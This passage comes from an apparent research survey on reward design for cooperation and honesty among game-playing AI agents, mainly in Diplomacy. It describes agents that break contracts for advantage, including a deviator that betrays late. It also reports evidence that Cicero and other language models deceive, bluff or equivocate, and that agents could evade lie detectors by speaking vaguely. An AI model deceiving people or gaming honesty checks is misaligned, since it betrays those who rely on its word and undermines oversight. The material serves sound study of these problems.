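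The theorem is useful for games such as Cleanup, where the total can grow, but not for Diplomacy under a constant-sum score. Every result in Diplomacy then has the same total and is therefore socially optimal, whichever players ally. Contracts can change only how the points are divided. In the work on negotiated teams that the DeepMind survey describes, agents formed coalitions and divided the gains roughly in line with a power index. At 12-10-8-4, where A, B and C have equal voting power, that would suggest similar shares for all three on average, even though A holds four more centres than C.

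### Caring about everybody's score

A designer can also leave the rules alone and make each agent value other players' scores. In the simplest version, player $i$ receives its own score $r_i$ plus a weight $\lambda$ on everyone else's:

$$u_i=r_i+\lambda\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

This sounds as though it would make agents kinder, but in a constant-sum game it does nothing at all for any $\lambda$ below 1. If the scores always add up to $K$, the others' scores add up to $K-r_i$, so

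$$u_i=r_i+\lambda(K-r_i)=(1-\lambda)\,r_i+\lambda K.$$

The agent's reward is its own score multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This doesn't change how it ranks outcomes or gambles, so its best responses and the game's Nash equilibria stay the same. With $\lambda=0.9$, an agent that would have gained 0.132 by attacking an ally gains 0.0132 instead, and still attacks. At $\lambda=1$ all outcomes are equally good, and above 1 the agent prefers to lose.

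The weight $\lambda$ does matter when the total reward can change, as it can under a victory-only reward. D would then earn $\lambda$ if anyone else won and nothing from a draw, so an agent meant to be considerate would have a reason to let A win. Discounting has a similar but milder effect. An early finish makes the discounted total larger, so the weight strengthens each player's preference for settling soon.

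### Caring about a partner

An agent that values only its partner's score does play differently. Let A receive $r_A+w\,r_B$. The table shows how A's two choices at 12-10-8-4 change the sum-of-squares scores, if the game then ends in a draw. (The figures are illustrative arithmetic.)

| A's choice | A's score | B's score | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take two centres from B | +0.132 | −0.120 | +0.012 |
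| Divide D's four centres with B | +0.041 | +0.048 | +0.088 |

With no weight on B's score, A prefers to attack B. As the weight $w$ rises, the attack becomes less attractive and the shared conquest more attractive, until they are equally good at about 0.54. A designer who expected A always to have a victim like D available could set $w$ just above that value.

If A cannot reach D, it can either attack B or leave things as they are. Even if A values B's score as much as its own, it gains by taking the two centres, because its own score rises by 0.132 while B's falls by 0.120. The difference comes from C and D, whose scores fall although they lose no centres. Squaring the centre counts rewards concentration, so A and B together score more from their 22 centres when A holds 14 of them than when it holds 12. A would leave B alone only if its weight on B's score exceeded 1.10.

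If two allied agents each value the other's score as much as their own, they act as one player. At 12-10-8-4, A and B have a joint score of 0.753, but it would rise to 1 if B gave A the six centres it needs to win, so both agents would prefer that. They would be completely loyal to each other, but B would no longer be trying to win. A designer who wanted B to negotiate as an independent power would need a different reward function.

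Proportional shares avoid the extra reward for concentration. When A takes from B, A's gain equals B's loss, so A is indifferent to attacking B at $w=1$ and still gains by attacking at any smaller weight.

### Envy and guilt

In *Inequity aversion*, a theory from behavioural economics, people dislike having less than others and, usually to a smaller degree, dislike having more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned it into a training reward. With $N$ players,

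$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes a player for being behind, which the researchers liken to envy, and the $\beta$ term penalizes a player for being ahead, which they liken to guilt. Players in a game with many steps rarely earn points at the same moment, so the program compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

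Jaques and colleagues compared their influence reward with an earlier method that penalizes agents for earning more than others (guilt) or less than others (envy). They used two apple-picking games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, where somebody has to clean the river, guilt helped and envy didn't. An agent ahead of the others could reduce its guilt penalty fastest by producing more apples for them to eat, and in a group of five agents with guilt, two did most of the cleaning. In Harvest, where agents have to hold back from picking, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to preserve the orchard. It did this by fining the agents that picked too much. Each fine takes 1 point from the agent that imposes it and 50 from the agent fined, so the group lost a large share of its points.

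The researchers acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit and that guilt works only if most of the group shares it. But they also see problems with rewarding every agent for the group's total points. An agent may then get credit for points that others earned, and agents trained this way depend on the partners they trained with.

In a constant-sum game, guilt has no effect on the player for whom it would matter most. If the scores add up to 1 and player $i$ is in the lead, its distances from the others add up to $Nr_i-1$, so

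$$U_i=\Big(1-\frac{\beta_i N}{N-1}\Big)r_i+\frac{\beta_i}{N-1}.$$

The leader's reward is again its own score times a number plus a constant. With seven players, a $\beta$ below 6/7 doesn't change the leader's preferences as long as it stays in the lead. Above 6/7, it would rather fall behind. Hughes and colleagues (2018) got their strongest results with a $\beta$ of only 0.05. Envy likewise doesn't change the preferences of a player in last place.

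The terms do affect players in the middle. Suppose A, B, C and D hold 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres. Under proportional shares, C would gain equally by taking a centre from A or from D. With either term in its reward, C prefers to take the centre from A, because it would then trail A and B by three centres in total instead of four, and lead D by five instead of six. Inequity aversion in Diplomacy would thus mostly reward ganging up on the leader, regardless of who had promised what to whom.

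### Partners the agent isn't sure about

Fixed weights have another weakness: an agent that always values its partner's score has no reason to react when the partner betrays it. *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) instead changes the weights in every game. The training program divides the players into random groups and gives each agent a random mixture of its own reward and those of others in its group. Each agent sees only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise varies. An agent that can't tell whether another player is a friend has to judge by how that player behaves.

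After training, Baker tested the agents in the original games without reward sharing. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained only on their own reward always defected. Those trained with random weights cooperated with copies of themselves and punished an opponent that always defected. Agents that shared rewards equally with their teammates, and knew who their teammates were, never learned to reciprocate, while looser sharing and more uncertainty led to reciprocity sooner.

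Baker also tested whether agents could form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, each player chooses another player or sits out. Two players who choose each other get 2 points each. A player whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the player it chose gets 1. If Alice and Bob have been choosing each other and Alice switches to a willing Eve, Alice gets 3 points that round and Bob loses 2. With five players, selfish agents formed no teams and averaged zero. Agents trained with random weights formed pairs that often lasted for most of the game.

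A harder game, Oasis, comes closer to an alliance against a third party. Three simulated creatures need food to survive and can attack each other, but there is only enough food for two. Selfish agents died about equally often. When agents had trained with random weights, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, so the other two were apparently keeping it away from the food. Agents trained this way still earned less than agents that trained in fixed teams of two against one. A thousand training updates required about 3.8 million games.

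These results are encouraging because the finished agents needed no reward for loyalty. However, the agents could not send messages in any of the games. A pair in Prisoner's Buddy can also stay together for ever, whereas Diplomacy allies who do well enough eventually compete for the 18 centres needed to win.

### A bonus for being allied

The most direct reward would be a fixed bonus per turn for each ally, but an agent could earn more from this bonus than from winning, without helping anybody. Suppose two players count as allies once both have declared an alliance, until one of them cancels it, and each receives 0.01 points per turn for that alliance. Victory is worth 1 point. With two turns a year, an agent that keeps alliances with all six opponents for ten years collects 1.2 points.

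The bonus might also preserve alliances in name only. If A takes two centres from B but doesn't cancel the alliance, both continue to earn the bonus. B would lose points by cancelling, so it has a reason to keep the alliance despite the attack.

Ending the bonus automatically after an attack would deter betrayal for a while. With ten years left, A would lose 0.20 points in future bonuses by attacking and gain 0.132 from B's two centres under sum-of-squares scoring, so it should stay loyal. With six years left, it would lose only 0.12, so it should attack.

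If a designer rewarded support orders instead of declarations, two players could collect the reward by ordering their units to support each other in provinces where no enemy is near. Even without such a reward, DipNet directed a larger share of its support orders to other powers' units after self-play, but less of that support was effective.

A better bonus would depend on what the cooperation achieved. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives the example of two households that want to run a large appliance at the same time. If both do so, the price goes up and they pay $500 each. If one waits half a day, it pays $550 and the other pays $250, which lowers the total, so both would benefit from taking turns. Each household's agent receives a bonus only if it cooperated, its own cost was below average, and the whole population's cost was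 below average. The bonus made turn-taking more likely, though households without such agents sometimes benefited more than those with them.

The last condition can't carry over to a constant-sum game, where the population's total is always the same and so never better than average. A Diplomacy version might require that A helped B and that the help raised both players' expected scores. A joint attack on C would then earn the bonus, but support in a quiet province would not. Garcia Segura and colleagues similarly gave their bonus for an outcome in which both players cooperated, not for calling it cooperation. In Diplomacy the designer would again need a good estimate of how the game would have gone without the help, and an agent that learned where the estimate was wrong could exploit the error to collect the bonus.

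### A cartel that nobody enforces

Even an alliance that produces a real joint gain may not survive if a member could gain more by betraying it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, study this problem in simulated markets where two sellers can ally against their customers by keeping prices high. Each seller could win more customers by undercutting the other, so economists expect a cartel to last only if its members expect to be punished for cheating.

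Tran and Yu test whether a seller would punish a rival for cheating, since prices alone don't reveal this. They copy a market in mid-game, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare how the other seller behaves in the copy and in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will also charge 1.63 in the next period, while one that ignores it will stay at 1.81.

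Researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to maximise its profit over time against different rivals. In self-play, it learned to ignore the other seller and add a fixed amount to its costs, which gave roughly competitive prices. Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. When trained instead against a cheater that undercut the high price in about half of all periods, it learned to match the cuts.

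When copies of these agents played each other, the last two kinds both charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the agents trained against the price-copier didn't react when one of them cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable. They had learned that cheating against the price-copier was unprofitable, but not how to make cheating unprofitable for a new rival. The agents trained against the cheater matched the cut in full, so the agent that made it lost money.

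The second cartel was still fragile. Only four of the nine training runs produced a pair that enforced high prices, two of them narrowly, and price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other seller matched them. The models were small and couldn't send messages, so the results are weak evidence of how a stronger agent would handle a Diplomacy alliance. But they show that two agents can earn a high joint score simply because neither has encountered a reason to cheat. Self-play makes this likely, because copies that don't cheat never give each other practice at responding to cheating.

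Agents trained against a cheater didn't learn the strongest response either, which was a price war. It would have stopped the cheater for ten periods and earned more than matching its cuts, but the agents first had to price below the competitive level, which they hardly ever tried. Each of the nine runs included about 40,000 replies to a cheat, and only 5 to 23 of them were price wars. When Tran and Yu replaced one reply in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen that reply itself, the model learned to start price wars in all four runs. As with the contracts in Gifting, the agents had to be made to take a useful action before they could learn its value. In three of the four runs, though, they started price wars only in situations like those where the researchers had forced them, and a 10% price cut was still profitable at the prices where the copies settled.

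## Promises, lies and sanctions

Cheating is harder to identify in Diplomacy than in a cartel, where a seller cheats openly by charging a lower price. Diplomacy players negotiate in ordinary language, and the same words and orders can have several explanations.

Suppose Germany wants to move into Burgundy and asks Italy, "Can you attack Marseilles from Piedmont this turn?" Italy replies, "Yes, I can do that." When everyone reveals their orders, the Italian army has gone from Piedmont to Tyrolia instead, next to the German centre at Munich. There are at least four explanations:

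- Italy lied. It had already decided on Tyrolia and wanted Germany to believe that it would attack Marseilles.
- Italy broke a promise. It meant to attack Marseilles and knew that Germany was relying on it, but then decided that Tyrolia was worth more.
- Italy changed its mind. It was only describing its current plan, and then it heard that Austria was about to enter Tyrolia.
- Italy withheld a plan. The attack was possible, so the reply was literally true, but Italy didn't mention where the army was really going.

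Lies and broken promises overlap, since a player who lies about its next move often breaks a promise too. A player breaks a promise when it doesn't do what it agreed to, so a program can check for this by comparing agreements with orders, provided the agreements are precise enough. Whether the player lied depends on what it was planning when it spoke, so a program that checks for lies also needs to know the player's plans at that time.

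A reward for winning doesn't depend directly on what players say to each other. Two games with the same orders end with the same score, so messages affect the reward only if they change somebody's orders. In Diplomacy, for example, training will encourage Italy to lie to Germany if the lie raises Italy's chance of winning from 20% to 25%. If Germany retaliates and the chance falls to 15%, training will discourage the lie, just as it would discourage a badly placed army.

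### Contracts that a program can check

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) replaced conversation with contracts that restrict the orders two players may give on the next turn. The agents came from Anthony and colleagues' work on no-press Diplomacy and kept their two networks unchanged, one that suggests orders and one that estimates each player's chance of winning. To choose its orders, an agent samples some candidates, simulates the next turn against orders that the other players are likely to give, and picks the candidate that gives it the highest average chance of winning.

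The researchers tried two protocols for making contracts. One of them, Mutual Proposal, allows only one kind of contract, a one-turn peace between two players. Neither player may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once. An agent proposes peace if it estimates from simulations that it has a better chance of winning with the contract than without it.

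Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists the exact orders that both players will give to all their units. Each agent can offer one contract to every other player. It then chooses one contract from those it has offered or received, and a contract takes effect only if both players choose it. Agents therefore compete for partners, and a very one-sided offer will probably fail.

To find offers that both sides might accept, the agents use the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two players' chances of winning under a deal, and $d_i^0$ and $d_j^0$ their chances without it, the rule picks the deal with the largest product of gains:

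$$(d_i-d_i^0)(d_j-d_j^0),$$

counting only deals that improve both players' chances. Suppose Italy would win 15% of the time without a deal and Germany 20%, and they can choose from three deals. The last column shows what happens if Italy could get 18% by dealing with Austria instead. (The figures are invented.)

| Deal | Italy's chance | Germany's chance | Product of gains | Product if Italy can get 18% elsewhere |
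|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Germany | 17% | 27% | 0.0014 | Italy refuses |
| Balanced | 19% | 24% | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| Favours Italy | 21% | 22% | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |

At first, the rule picks the balanced deal, although the one that favours Germany has a larger total gain. Once Italy has a better alternative, the rule picks the deal that favours Italy. The agents estimate these alternatives by simulating the deals that every pair of players might make, then updating each player's fallback several times.

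An agent can't examine every contract, because a turn in Diplomacy has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions. Instead, it samples possible orders for itself and its partner, keeps those most promising for the two of them, and estimates the value of each remaining combination by simulation.

When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't under the Propose-Choose protocol, and up to 56% more often under the peace protocol. Each result comes from 10,000 games. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more potential partners. It came at the expense of the players that couldn't negotiate, so all seven players could not have it at once.

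### Agents that break their contracts

The rules of Diplomacy don't make agreements binding, so Kramár and colleagues next let some agents, which they call deviators, break them. A Simple Deviator signs contracts like any other agent and then chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, but breaks the contract itself whenever its best orders overall look better than the best orders the contract allows.

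Even Simple Deviators beat agents that always kept their word. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest agents. Neither type of deviator was trained to deceive. Both used the same value network as the honest agents, and the only change was removing the restriction on orders.

It isn't clear that a Conditional Deviator lies. While negotiating, it evaluates a contract exactly as an honest agent does, and it considers breaking the contract only when it chooses its orders, so it has no plan to cheat when it signs. This doesn't help its partners, however, because they can place very little trust in a promise from an agent that always recalculates afterwards.

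The researchers designed two defences. A Binary Negotiator makes no further contracts with a player who has broken one with it. A Sanctioning Agent also starts to play against the deviator. For the rest of the game, it chooses orders to maximise

$$V_i-\alpha V_j,$$

where $V_i$ is its own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the deviator's, and $\alpha$ is 1. Suppose one set of orders gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. Before the breach, the agent would choose the first set. Afterwards it chooses the second, giving up three percentage points to cost the deviator ten.

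Refusing to deal with cheats greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and in some line-ups reversed it. Sanctions were even more effective. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents did. Until somebody breaks a contract, agents with either defence play exactly like the honest negotiators, so they lose nothing by having it.

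### The deviator that waits

A Conditional Deviator is an easy target for sanctions because it cheats for even a slight gain and provokes its neighbours early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore optimised a Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents. It keeps every contract until the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the danger of retaliation is below another. From then on, it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

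The measure of danger is low when all the agent's contract partners are weak, because they can't do much harm. It is also low when one partner is so dominant among the remaining players that it would probably try to hold the agent back anyway, so a breach gives it little extra reason to attack. The researchers searched a grid of possible thresholds and played more than 40,000 games for each combination.

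The best Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its contracts under the peace protocol and 99.7% under Propose-Choose. It won only slightly more often than the Sanctioning Agents, by 1.7% under the peace protocol and 1.0% under Propose-Choose. In a seven-player game that always has a winner, winning 1.7% more often raises the win rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

When the Learned Deviator broke a contract, it did so late in the game. Under the peace protocol, the breach came on average on turn 82, in games that averaged 101 turns, and the deviator won 53.1% of those games. It may well have been winning some of them before the breach. People who play Diplomacy sometimes do the same, keeping their promises for years before one decisive betrayal. The researchers suggest that the game encourages this pattern.

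These results show how much honesty a designer can get from agents rewarded only for winning. The Learned Deviator received no reward for keeping its word, but six neighbours with a credible threat made it almost perfectly reliable. However, it was least reliable when its partners had the most to lose. An ally that keeps 997 promises in 1,000 can still win through one of the three it breaks. This deviator had only two thresholds to adjust, so a more flexible learner might find a larger advantage.

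### Why the punishers might stop

The sanctions worked because the researchers fixed $\alpha$ at 1. If the Sanctioning Agents could also learn, and learned only to win, they might well stop punishing. Punishing a deviator lowers an agent's chance of winning for the rest of the game and cannot undo the breach. If five other players are already punishing the same deviator, the sixth does better by not joining in. Punishment is useful mainly because it deters other players from breaches, and much of that benefit goes to the punisher's neighbours.

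In a population of honest agents, nobody breaks contracts, so agents that would punish a breach get the same rewards as agents that wouldn't. Learning therefore does nothing to preserve the habit of punishing. Once enough agents have lost it, breaking contracts becomes advantageous again. Tran and Yu's cartels had a similar weakness.

Sanctioning Agents also have a reason to become deviators, since the Learned Deviator does slightly better than they do. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only near an equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, cooperation can be fully stable.

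*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests that playing several games against the same opponents, or tracking reputations, might prevent this decline. Either would let opponents punish a breach on turn 82 in the next game, even if they couldn't in the current one. However, a reputation based on the share of contracts kept would hardly distinguish the Learned Deviator from an honest agent, so the measure would have to give more weight to the most damaging breaches.

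### Was Cicero honest?

In these experiments it is clear who broke a contract, but people still disagree about whether Cicero, Meta's program that negotiates in English, was honest. Meta's researchers said in a 2022 *Science* paper that Cicero was largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. It wrote its messages to fit the moves it was planning at the time.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) disputed this claim in *AI Deception*. In their best-known example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England through the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and reported back to Germany once England was reassured. They also describe promises that Cicero broke when they no longer benefited it. After a technical failure took it offline, Cicero once told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

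These examples are different kinds of falsehood. Cicero kept revising its plans during negotiations, so it could make a promise that matched its current plan and later break it. That would be consistent with Meta's claim. The North Sea example is harder to explain as a change of mind, because the agreement with Germany came before the reassurance to England. We could only be certain that it was a lie if we knew which orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. The remark about the girlfriend had no obvious strategic purpose and probably came from imitating the way people chat.

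*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen games between people and Cicero, in which people played for more than 200 hours in total. Cicero consistently outplayed them but struggled with both deception and persuasion, so it seems to have won more through tactics than through skilful lying. This doesn't establish that Cicero was honest, since it may have lied badly. Park and colleagues' examples are good evidence that it sometimes deceived people, but a few chosen examples can't show how often.

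### Offers that are too good to be true

A lie detector is more useful if it works before the victim gives its orders. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a detector using Cicero's value function, which estimates the future reward each player can expect after a given set of orders. The method looks for proposals that a liar could use to lure a victim.

Suppose Italy proposes that Germany move from Munich to Burgundy while Italy attacks Marseilles. Let $i$ be Germany, which receives the proposal, and $j$ be Italy, which sends it. Orders with a hat, $\hat a_i$ and $\hat a_j$, are the ones in the proposal, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are what the players might otherwise do. The program calculates three quantities:

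$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Bait}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)\\
\text{Switch}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)\\
\text{Edge}&=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)
\end{aligned}$$

Bait is what Germany gains by accepting if Italy keeps its word. Switch is what Germany loses if it accepts and Italy does something else. Edge is what Italy gains from Germany's acceptance if Italy was going to do something else anyway.

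For example, suppose Germany can expect 0.24 if both follow the proposal, 0.20 if it stays in Munich while Italy attacks Marseilles, and 0.13 if it moves while Italy goes to Tyrolia. Bait is then 0.04 and Switch is 0.11. If Italy can expect 0.22 by going to Tyrolia when Germany accepts, and 0.17 when Germany doesn't, Edge is 0.05. The offer is attractive to Germany, dangerous if false, and useful to Italy as a trick. (These numbers are invented too.)

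The method is counterfactual because it compares the proposal with orders that the players might give instead. The program first translates the message into orders, using a formal representation of its meaning. It then passes the three quantities and a numerical summary of the message's wording to a small neural network, which classifies the message as deceptive or not.

The training and test messages came from twelve human games in which the players had marked their own lies, 842 out of 17,289 messages. The test used 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. The detector flagged 20 messages, of which 19 were lies (a precision of 0.950), and it missed the other 61 lies (a recall of 0.238). The precision is rather uncertain because it is based on only 20 flagged messages. A small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, caught 55.1% of the lies when asked directly, but it flagged nearly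 half of all messages and had a precision of only 0.095.

Of the 61 missed lies, 41 contained no proposal that the program could translate into orders. Correcting the translations of the other 20 by hand raised recall only to 0.300. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted high recall, so that players would stop and think about any suspicious offer, but their detector flags few offers, though it is usually right about those it flags.

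In the single false alarm, Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a manoeuvre and kept the promise, although it could have gained by breaking it. The approach is limited because its three quantities measure the opportunity to deceive, which an honest player can also have.

The researchers also tried the detector on Meta's collection of games between people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of the sampled messages, and human reviewers judged 72.7% of the flagged ones to be deceptive. But the reviewers compared each sender's proposal with its final orders, so they were checking for broken promises rather than lies. These figures also don't give Cicero's rate of deception, because people sent some of the messages and nobody counted the lies the detector missed.

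### Does competition alone produce deception?

Three studies from 2026 examine language models that nobody had told to deceive. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models compete for a client's contract in 50 business scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities and costs, and its only aim is to be chosen. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o has access to the truth and counts false claims, but it can't penalise anyone.

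After one session, a bidder reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions, but its underlying network doesn't change. The table shows the range across six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when their instructions didn't mention deception.

| Measure | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
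| Turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

The models were therefore deceiving the client in most sessions before they learned anything from competing. Rewriting made deception more frequent, but it may also have improved the bids in other ways, so the rise in wins doesn't show how much the false claims helped.

Ying and colleagues also steered some models towards honesty or deception while the models rewrote their own instructions. Gemini won every bid when steered towards honesty, which seems to contradict the paper's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*. But about 40% of turns still contained deception, and Gemini and Kimi K2 averaged between 5.3 and 5.4 deceptive claims per session, up from about 3.7 with neutral guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but by their own definition the measure counts falsehoods,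 so these two models made more false claims when steered towards honesty.

The Among Us study, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, used 1,100 games between copies of Llama 3.2. The models received no training on the game, only prompts that gave them a role and its aim. Another model, Gemini, sorted deceptive statements into falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) and equivocation (being misleadingly vague). Equivocation accounted for 91.2% and falsification for 2.2%. None of the three significantly predicted who won.

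Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. The study attributes this to social pressure, but those games also have more meetings, and so more chances to equivocate. A model may answer vaguely because it doesn't remember what it saw. And an impostor has to hide its identity to win, so the deception comes partly from the role and not from competition alone.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 20 copies of GPT-5 mini each manage industry and armed forces while depleting a shared biosphere. They can win together by surviving for 40 turns, or one can win by eliminating everyone else, but all lose if the biosphere runs out. Each agent can announce whom it will attack next turn. An announcement counts as a lie if it doesn't match what the agent then does.

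By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it permitted lying. Most lies were bluffs, where an agent threatened somebody but didn't attack anyone, or diversions, where it attacked a different target. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of announcements. Only 0.4% to 2% of all announcements were backstabs, where an agent announced peace and then attacked, but the share of peace promises that agents broke could be considerably higher. Showing agents how truthful their neighbours had been reduced backstabs but didn't change the overall share of lies much.

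The 44% probably includes many changes of mind. An agent announces its plan one turn before it acts, and in the meantime its target may have built a larger army or another neighbour may have become vulnerable. The measure can't distinguish an agent that responds to such changes from one that never meant what it said. If Italy had said "I will attack Marseilles" and then gone to Tyrolia, the statement would have counted as a lie whatever the reason.

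These studies show that language models often mislead others without being instructed to. None of them isolates competition as the cause, because all the agents were competing and the models had already learned a great deal about bargaining, bluffing and advertising from human text. A better test would give the same models the same task twice, once with conflicting payoffs and once without. *Welfare Diplomacy* came closer by comparing GPT-4 under two scoring rules, but it used few games and a model from 2023.

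Agents can also be assigned to deceive others. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave some agents in a simulated New York the goal of talking others into routes past billboards, and trained both sides over ten rounds. The travellers immediately rejected more than 90% of suggestions to go to a billboard, but even in their safest round, 70.7% of travellers passed one at some point. Agents that can recognise a bad suggestion may still be vulnerable to longer, less direct persuasion.

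### Rewarding honesty, punishing breaches and binding agreements

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the training reward for each detected lie. The average penalty per lie has to exceed what the agent gains by lying, so a detector that misses most lies requires a larger penalty. With a recall of 0.238, a penalty of $c$ reduces a liar's reward by only $0.238c$ on average. If a win is worth 1, deterring a lie that raises the chance of winning by five percentage points requires $c$ to be at least 0.21. For a lie that raises it by 50 points, $c$ has to be at least 2.1, more than twice the value of a win.

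An agent could also avoid the penalty without becoming more honest. Wongkamjan and colleagues' detector misses lies that don't mention specific orders, so an agent trained against it would have a reason to speak vaguely, as the Among Us models did. Or it might stop making promises, like the agents in Gifting that refused to sign contracts when breaking one carried a penalty. None of the experiments above trained an agent with a reward for honesty. Ying and colleagues only gave their models guidance in words, with mixed results.

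To punish a breach, a Sanctioning Agent needs to know only what its partner agreed to and what it did, not what it intended. This makes the method hard to fool, but it also means the agent punishes an honest change of mind as severely as a planned betrayal. The method depends on having enough strong players who are willing to accept losses in order to punish, and it fails when the victim is too weak to retaliate or the game is nearly over. Unlike a penalty in training, the threat comes from the other players, so it also works against agents that somebody else has trained.

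Binding agreements remove the temptation to cheat, and they produced the largest gains from negotiation in Kramár and colleagues' experiments. But they change the rules of the game. An agent that has only dealt with partners who can't cheat has no reason to learn whom to trust, and it would lose badly to a Conditional Deviator under the normal rules. A binding contract also covers only what it specifies, so Italy could sign a one-turn contract to attack Marseilles, carry it out exactly, and move towards Munich the next turn.

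## Adding human play and written instructions to the objective

Agents trained by self-play can settle on conventions that people don't share, so an agent's score in games with copies of itself is a poor guide to how well it will play with people. To address this, a designer can add human play to the objective or give a written objective to a language model, which has already learned from human writing.

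### Conventions that people don't share

A support order works only if it names the move that the partner makes. Suppose Germany, with an army in Munich, and Italy, with one in Venice, want to drive an Austrian army out of Tyrolia. Either can attack while the other supports. If they expect different arrangements, the attack fails, either because both support and nobody moves or because both attack and all three armies have equal strength. A player who has learned only one arrangement will fail with partners who use the other.

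In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues used this kind of mismatch to explain the results of DORA, an agent they trained through self-play without human games. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with an average score of 87% over 26 games. They also tested it in the seven-player game with SearchBot, a program by Gray and colleagues based on human games. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot scored 11.0%, less than the even share of 14.3%, while one SearchBot among six copies of DORA scored 1.1%.

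The researchers also trained DORA a second time from a different random start. One copy from either run scored between 3% and 8% against six copies from the other. If one run had simply produced a stronger player, that player should have scored above 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, so the two versions had probably learned incompatible conventions.

Another version started from networks trained on human games and scored 36.3% against six SearchBots. It did best when training stopped early and the network that suggested orders during training games stayed fixed. Human games were therefore a useful starting point, but training also needed a way to keep the agent's play close to them.

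### A penalty for departing from human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* puts this restraint into the objective. It first trains a network to imitate human orders. This network's policy, $\tau_i$, is called the anchor. The agent then chooses its own policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is its expected score and $D_{KL}$ is the same divergence that the influence reward uses, here between the agent's probabilities and the human ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets the price of being different. At zero the agent only maximises its score, and at very large values it only imitates people.

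For a single decision, with the other players' policies fixed, the solution has a simple form. Let $Q(a)$ be the expected score after action $a$. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

At the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This means that $Q(a)-\lambda\ln(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every action, which gives

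$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

In words: multiply each human probability by $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.

Suppose that in some position people betray an ally 20% of the time, and betrayal is worth 0.1 more than loyalty. The human odds of betrayal are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. With $\lambda=0.1$, the formula multiplies them by $e^{1}\approx 2.72$, which gives odds of 0.68 and a probability of about 40%. With $\lambda=0.02$, it multiplies them by $e^{5}\approx 148$, and the agent betrays about 97% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens if betrayal is a mistake that costs 0.1. (The figures are illustrative.)

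| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Betrayal worth 0.1 more | Betrayal worth 0.1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.02 | 97% | 0.2% |

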